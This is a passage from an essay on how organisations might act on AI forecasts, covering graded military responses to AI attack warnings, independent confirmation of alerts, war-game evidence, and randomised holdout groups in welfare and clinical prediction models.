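The sceptic is therefore mostly right about displays that show a complete answer with a note of doubt. The case against abstention is weaker, because abstaining leaves the user no answer to follow. The film experiments suggest that this could matter a great deal, since people were quite willing to admit ignorance until an answer was available. But the AI in those experiments did not abstain, so they cannot show whether people would also admit ignorance after a model declined to answer.

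## Procedures that match the response to the strength of the evidence

An organisation can decide in advance what its staff may do in response to a forecast, whatever software they use. The basic action threshold offers only two choices, acting and not acting. Most organisations have more options, and a warning too weak to justify the drastic ones can still justify the mild ones.

### Five levels of military response

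Dennis Phua applies this idea to armed forces in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He starts from the Chinese military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Other governments could see the ships and aircraft, but could not be sure whether China was sending a political message, trying to coerce Taiwan or preparing for war. AI can detect such movements faster, but Phua argues that interpreting them is much harder to speed up, so leaders may react before they understand what the movements mean.

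He suggests that crisis procedures should distinguish between internal alerts, reversible readiness measures, visible military movements, public signals, and commitments to allies. Before acting on an AI warning, officials would ask whether others can see the response, whether it can be reversed if the assessment changes, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their options too early.

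Suppose that on Monday country A's AI system estimates a 20% chance that country B will attack within a week, because fuel trucks have arrived at two of B's missile bases. A's officials might answer the four questions like this:

| Possible response | Visible to B? | Reversible? | Creates a commitment? | Narrows options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert analysts and recheck satellite images | No | Yes | No | No |
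| Cancel leave for air defence crews | Possibly | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Move bombers to other airfields | Yes | Partly, since B will remember the move | No | Yes, if B goes on alert |
| Threaten B publicly with retaliation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, because backing down would look weak |
| Promise to defend an ally | Probably | Only by damaging the alliance | Yes | Yes |

On Monday A takes only the first two steps. Its analysts find that B also moved fuel at this time last year, before an exercise, and they lower the estimate to 10%. On Tuesday B's missile crews cancel a rest day, and the estimate rises to 25%. A general wants to move the bombers. The officials reply that B would see this and might go on alert, which A's system could count as further evidence of an attack. They telephone B instead, and B says it is holding an exercise. On Wednesday new images show the crews packing up, so A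 stands down.

This works because A can safely wait until Wednesday. If B could destroy all the bombers on the ground within minutes, A might lose its ability to retaliate by waiting. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous. His questions don't determine how high a probability would justify moving the bombers, but they show why that threshold should be higher than the one for cancelling leave. A false alarm does more harm when the response is hard to reverse, and a visible response can make an attack more likely.

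A hidden precaution may alarm B more than an announced one, so secret measures are not always safer. Even gathering evidence can cause alarm because, as Phua points out, an opponent may see extra surveillance as a search for targets.

Phua reports no test of his proposed scheme. Aid agencies have used a simpler graded response. In Bangladesh, for example, a first flood forecast prompted only preparations, and a second triggered the release of the cash.

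### Limiting the uses of AI warnings

The agreement between Xi and Biden on nuclear launch decisions doesn't cover AI warnings. Benjamin Zala, of Monash University, wants limits on those too. He argues, in a policy brief in Erskine's collection *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, that states can balance the benefits and risks of AI in early warning by restricting what they use the data for. He would give priority to calculating how to evade an attack and to verifying arms control agreements, where AI can pick out unusual patterns.

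A false alarm in arms control verification might lead to an awkward question or an unnecessary inspection, and both sides would have time to sort it out. Moving weapons to evade a suspected attack is less clearly safe. A submarine can change course unnoticed, but a missile launcher that leaves its base may look as if it is preparing to fire. Zala has in mind manoeuvres during an actual attack, when appearances matter less, but in a false alarm there is no attack, and the other side will see only the launcher moving.

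Zala also thinks AI could make a state more confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. This would raise the value of waiting, since a government that knows it can retaliate later has less reason to act on a weak warning.

His limits would be hard to enforce once leaders had seen a warning, because a president who knows that a system has predicted an attack can't easily ignore the prediction when deciding whether to strike. The limits would be more practical if the data went only to people with a permitted use for them, though officials might then face an inquiry for keeping a correct warning from the president. Like Phua's scheme, this recommendation has not been tested in a trial.

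### When a second source is independent

Messmer notes that early warning systems already combine different kinds of sensors. A stricter rule would forbid any serious response until an independent source had confirmed the warning. Soviet ground radars provided such a check in September 1983.

Independence is essential. Suppose a model looks for 100 real cases among 10,000, and officials respond only when a second, equally accurate model also raises a flag.

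| Rule | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two models with independent errors | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Two models trained on similar data | about 86 | 396 | 18% |

The last row is for a hypothetical second model that repeats 80% of the first model's false alarms and 95% of its correct flags. A matching flag from the second model barely raises the probability, but an official who believed the models were independent would think the probability was 77%.

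Two models can make the same errors even if different companies built them. For example, if neither model's training data include a certain kind of military exercise, both may misclassify it as preparation for an attack. An organisation can check for shared errors by running both models on past cases and counting how often they are wrong about the same ones. There are no records of surprise nuclear attacks to test them on, but the organisation can compare their false alarms using data from the many days when no attack occurred.

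Sensors that work on different physical principles are a better check than two models reading the same images. Sunlight on clouds may confuse a satellite's infrared sensor, but it won't produce a missile track on radar. However, a second sensor can confirm only what is in the sky. In 1995, more sensors would have confirmed that a rocket had taken off from Norway, but they couldn't have shown what the people who launched it intended.

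With independent models, the rule also increases the number of missed cases from 10 to 19. An attacker might disable the second sensor first, so the procedure has to specify what officials should do when that sensor isn't working, as opposed to working and detecting nothing.

### Whether it helps to stop and question the AI

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes the Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan exercise in more detail. The participants were experts on technology and the region rather than serving leaders. In the scenario, China blockaded Taiwan, and a hypothetical AI assistant could suggest military actions and explain their likely consequences.

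The experts immediately wanted to know how the assistant worked, why it recommended what it did, and how its advice compared with that of the people in the room. They therefore had to judge its reliability, as they would an adviser's. Other uses of AI added to the uncertainty. For example, officials might have to deal with public anger over a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest. If China had handed some decisions to an AI system, they might not know whether an aggressive move was deliberate or a malfunction.

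Chivvis and Kavanagh think the delay could do harm or good. The United States might lose the initiative and stay a step behind China. But an AI assistant that challenged the favoured plan could break up groupthink, and better decisions might be worth the extra time. They also warn that people who trust the system too much may all adopt its view, and one expert compared having it in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

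*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 war game at George Mason University that gives some support to the case against caution. A human council and a council played by GPT-4 each managed the same Taiwan crisis against a team playing China. The humans threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 mostly tried to calm things down. The China team backed down when it faced the humans, but when it faced GPT-4, it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for invading Taiwan.

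This was a single game, and Americans played the Chinese side. The China team was also not fully separated from the human council's discussions, so it may have known more about the humans' resolve than a real opponent would. The human council was not aggressive in everything, since it decided not to defend the two islands by force. More importantly, the game compared a cautious strategy with an assertive one, and a council can take its time and still choose to be assertive. The Carnegie exercise did involve delay, but Chivvis and Kavanagh report no comparison with a group that had no assistant. Neither exercise can show whether delay itself improves or worsens outcomes.

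Governments could avoid some of the delay by finding out before a crisis what data a system learned from and how often it raises false alarms. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend hands-on training for this reason. During the crisis, leaders would then need to ask only about the specific warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions the possibility that knowing the risks of AI will make decision-makers more careful about using it for early warning at all.

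Care may matter more with machines than with people because opponents may be less forgiving of a machine's mistakes. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment in which people were more willing to retaliate after an accidental killing if the weapon used AI than if it had only a human operator. In another brief in Erskine's collection, the law professor Ashley Deeks concludes that states should not replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate.

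### Trials before adoption

Hospitals, schools and welfare offices make the same kind of decision thousands of times, so they can learn from comparisons that a government facing a single crisis can't make. The simplest is a silent test, in which the model makes forecasts and nobody acts on them, as in the Kent police trial. This measures accuracy but doesn't show whether acting on the forecasts would help.

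To learn whether acting on a forecast helps, an organisation needs to test the forecast and the response together. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. This is good evidence for the programme as a whole, but the extra advice might have helped just as much without the data. Finding out would require a third group of students who got the same amount of advice from advisers with no access to forecasts.

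If an organisation expects to give everyone the tool eventually, it can randomise the starting dates. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Welsh trial that used this design to introduce a model of emergency hospital admissions. The clinics that have not yet started are the comparison group for those that have.

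### Ignoring some flags at random

A trial run before adoption goes out of date as the population and the available treatments change. An agency can keep measuring the effect of its help by not acting on a random share of its flags. Suppose a model flags 585 people, of whom 90 will suffer the event if nobody helps, and that help prevents half of these events. The agency picks 117 of them at random and doesn't tell its staff that they were flagged. These people still get the ordinary service, but not the extra help that a flag would prompt.

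| Flagged people | Number | Events | Share with event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff act on the flag | 468 | 36 | 7.7% |
| Staff never see the flag | 117 | 18 | 15.4% |

In the second group, 99 of the 117 flags (about 85%) were false alarms. Comparing the two rows shows that the help halves the risk. If staff had acted on every flag, 45 people would have had the event and 540 would not. The agency could not have known that 495 of those 540 were false alarms and that the help had prevented the event for the other 45.

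With a group of 117, the real share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%, so the agency would need a larger group or several years of data for a more precise estimate. The group also has to be chosen at random. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, point out that an agency can't just use people who received a score but no treatment. Staff usually have a reason for leaving someone untreated, such as a low score.

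Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a related design in a live system. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model flags requests that may be fraudulent, and staff review them. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department mixes a control group of randomly selected requests in with the flagged ones. Reviewers don't see a risk score and aren't told whether the model picked a case.

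This is the reverse of the example, because staff look at extra cases instead of ignoring flagged ones. The difference makes sense because fraud, unlike a heart attack, often comes to light only when someone checks. A department that reviewed only flagged requests would learn little about the rest, like a police force that patrols only where its model predicts crime. Hiding the score from reviewers also gives them less opportunity to defer to it.

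DWP found that in 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. If reviewers found fraud in 2% of random requests, they would find it in about 6% of those the model flagged, and the other 94% would be false alarms. The harm to people wrongly flagged is small compared with a prison sentence. Approved requests that the model had flagged took a median of one day longer to pay, though a day can matter to someone with no money.

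The monitoring also showed that the model flagged some age groups more often than the comparison group, although its flags for them were less likely to be right. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* identifies these groups as claimants aged 45 and over, and says that the model also over-referred people who were not British nationals. DWP decided to keep using the model and retrain it. In a letter to Parliament, DWP put the direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests.

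These results depend on reviewers' decisions, and reviewers can misjudge who is committing fraud. A random sample removes the model's influence over which cases they see, but it does not correct for their own prejudices.

### The objection to leaving people untreated

In the worked example, the agency could have prevented nine of the 18 events in the comparison group, so nine people suffered for the sake of measuring its forecasts. Doctors are supposed to do their best for each patient, which seems to rule out hiding a useful score.

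Chislett and colleagues take the objection seriously. Researchers usually justify randomised trials by saying that nobody yet knows which treatment is better, but this justification fails once a score has proved helpful. Patients might also reasonably expect their doctor to use every available tool, and feel deceived if they learned the hospital had withheld one.

The main argument for keeping a comparison group is that everyone's forecasts get worse without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate this with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but can cause harm, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. If a hospital retrained the score on women who had already taken aspirin because of their scores, the new score could seriously underestimate the risk to women like them.

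Repeated retraining doesn't fix this. In another of their examples, a patient has a 50% risk untreated and a 10% risk with full treatment. The score might settle at 30%, which leads to a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient is getting too little treatment.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, if risks drift over time and more accurate scores lead to better care, the total cost of using a comparison group can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. Eight times as many patients would then mean about four times the cost. The cost of a score that stays biased grows in proportion to N, so it would be eight times as high. This result supports using a comparison group in a large population, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital may impose the cost on particular people.

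Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, which could make the new score less accurate. Whole hospitals could also be randomised, so that all patients in the same hospital get the same care. Chislett and colleagues think this offers some ethical protection, though it makes care depend on where a patient lives.

Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether it is acceptable to withhold scores from a comparison group depends on the model. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors treat it as one of many pieces of information, so withholding it from some patients is unlikely to do immediate harm. Chislett and colleagues reject a comparison group for the widely used hospital sepsis model, even with consent, because sepsis can kill quickly and the patients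 are in no state to agree.

That second verdict assumes that the alerts help, which is far from certain when the model misses so many cases of sepsis. If nobody knows whether the alerts save lives, the usual justification for a trial applies again, and continuing to use them without a trial may be worse than running one.

The objection can also be weaker when help is scarce. An agency with enough money to help 468 of 585 flagged people has to leave 117 without help, and choosing them by lottery is arguably as fair as any other method. The agency can also help the comparison group later, as in the flood trials in Nepal and Bangladesh. When the response is a police search or detention, the people left alone are better off, and the risk falls on the possible victims of any crime they commit, who are outside the trial and have not consented to it.

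### Expiry dates and decision records

A flag should expire after a set period unless new evidence supports it, and that period should be shorter when the risk changes faster. In the illustrative figures for the Los Angeles crime model, the effect of a burglary has almost disappeared after a month, so a flag based on one could reasonably expire by then. Chicago's police left people's scores unchanged for more than two years.

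Renewing a flag has to depend on evidence that didn't come from the flag itself. If police search a flagged man 20 times and find a little cannabis twice, those finds shouldn't renew his flag unless the police also count the 18 searches that found nothing. DWP has a modest safeguard of this kind, because a person who is refused an advance can apply again. No trial discussed here has tested expiry dates, so the case for them rests on the harm that outdated flags can do.

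Models also need review dates. In Erskine's collection, Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams recommend that defence organisations decide in advance which events should prompt a reassessment of a system's risks. A new type of sensor or a change in an opponent's exercises would be sensible triggers.

These checks work well only if staff record what they did because of each forecast. A useful record would include the forecast, the model version, what the staff member planned to do before seeing the forecast, what they did, and how anyone learned the outcome. Deeks also wants armed forces to review AI errors openly, and suggests following the example of civilian casualty reviews.

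Such records are hard to keep. Chislett and colleagues say that most British healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record every action that follows a score. Even a detailed log may not show how much the score influenced a doctor who also examined the patient. Software that records the doctor's judgement before showing the forecast would help. But if staff act on every flag, even perfect records include no one who was flagged and left alone, so they can't replace the comparison group.

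However, records of which flags staff acted on can help explain the comparison. Suppose that staff received 468 flags and acted on only half of them, chosen without regard to risk. If the risk across all 468 cases fell from 15.4% to 7.7%, the help must have prevented nearly every event among the people who received it. The agency would gain more by getting its staff to act on the other 234 flags than by buying a better model.
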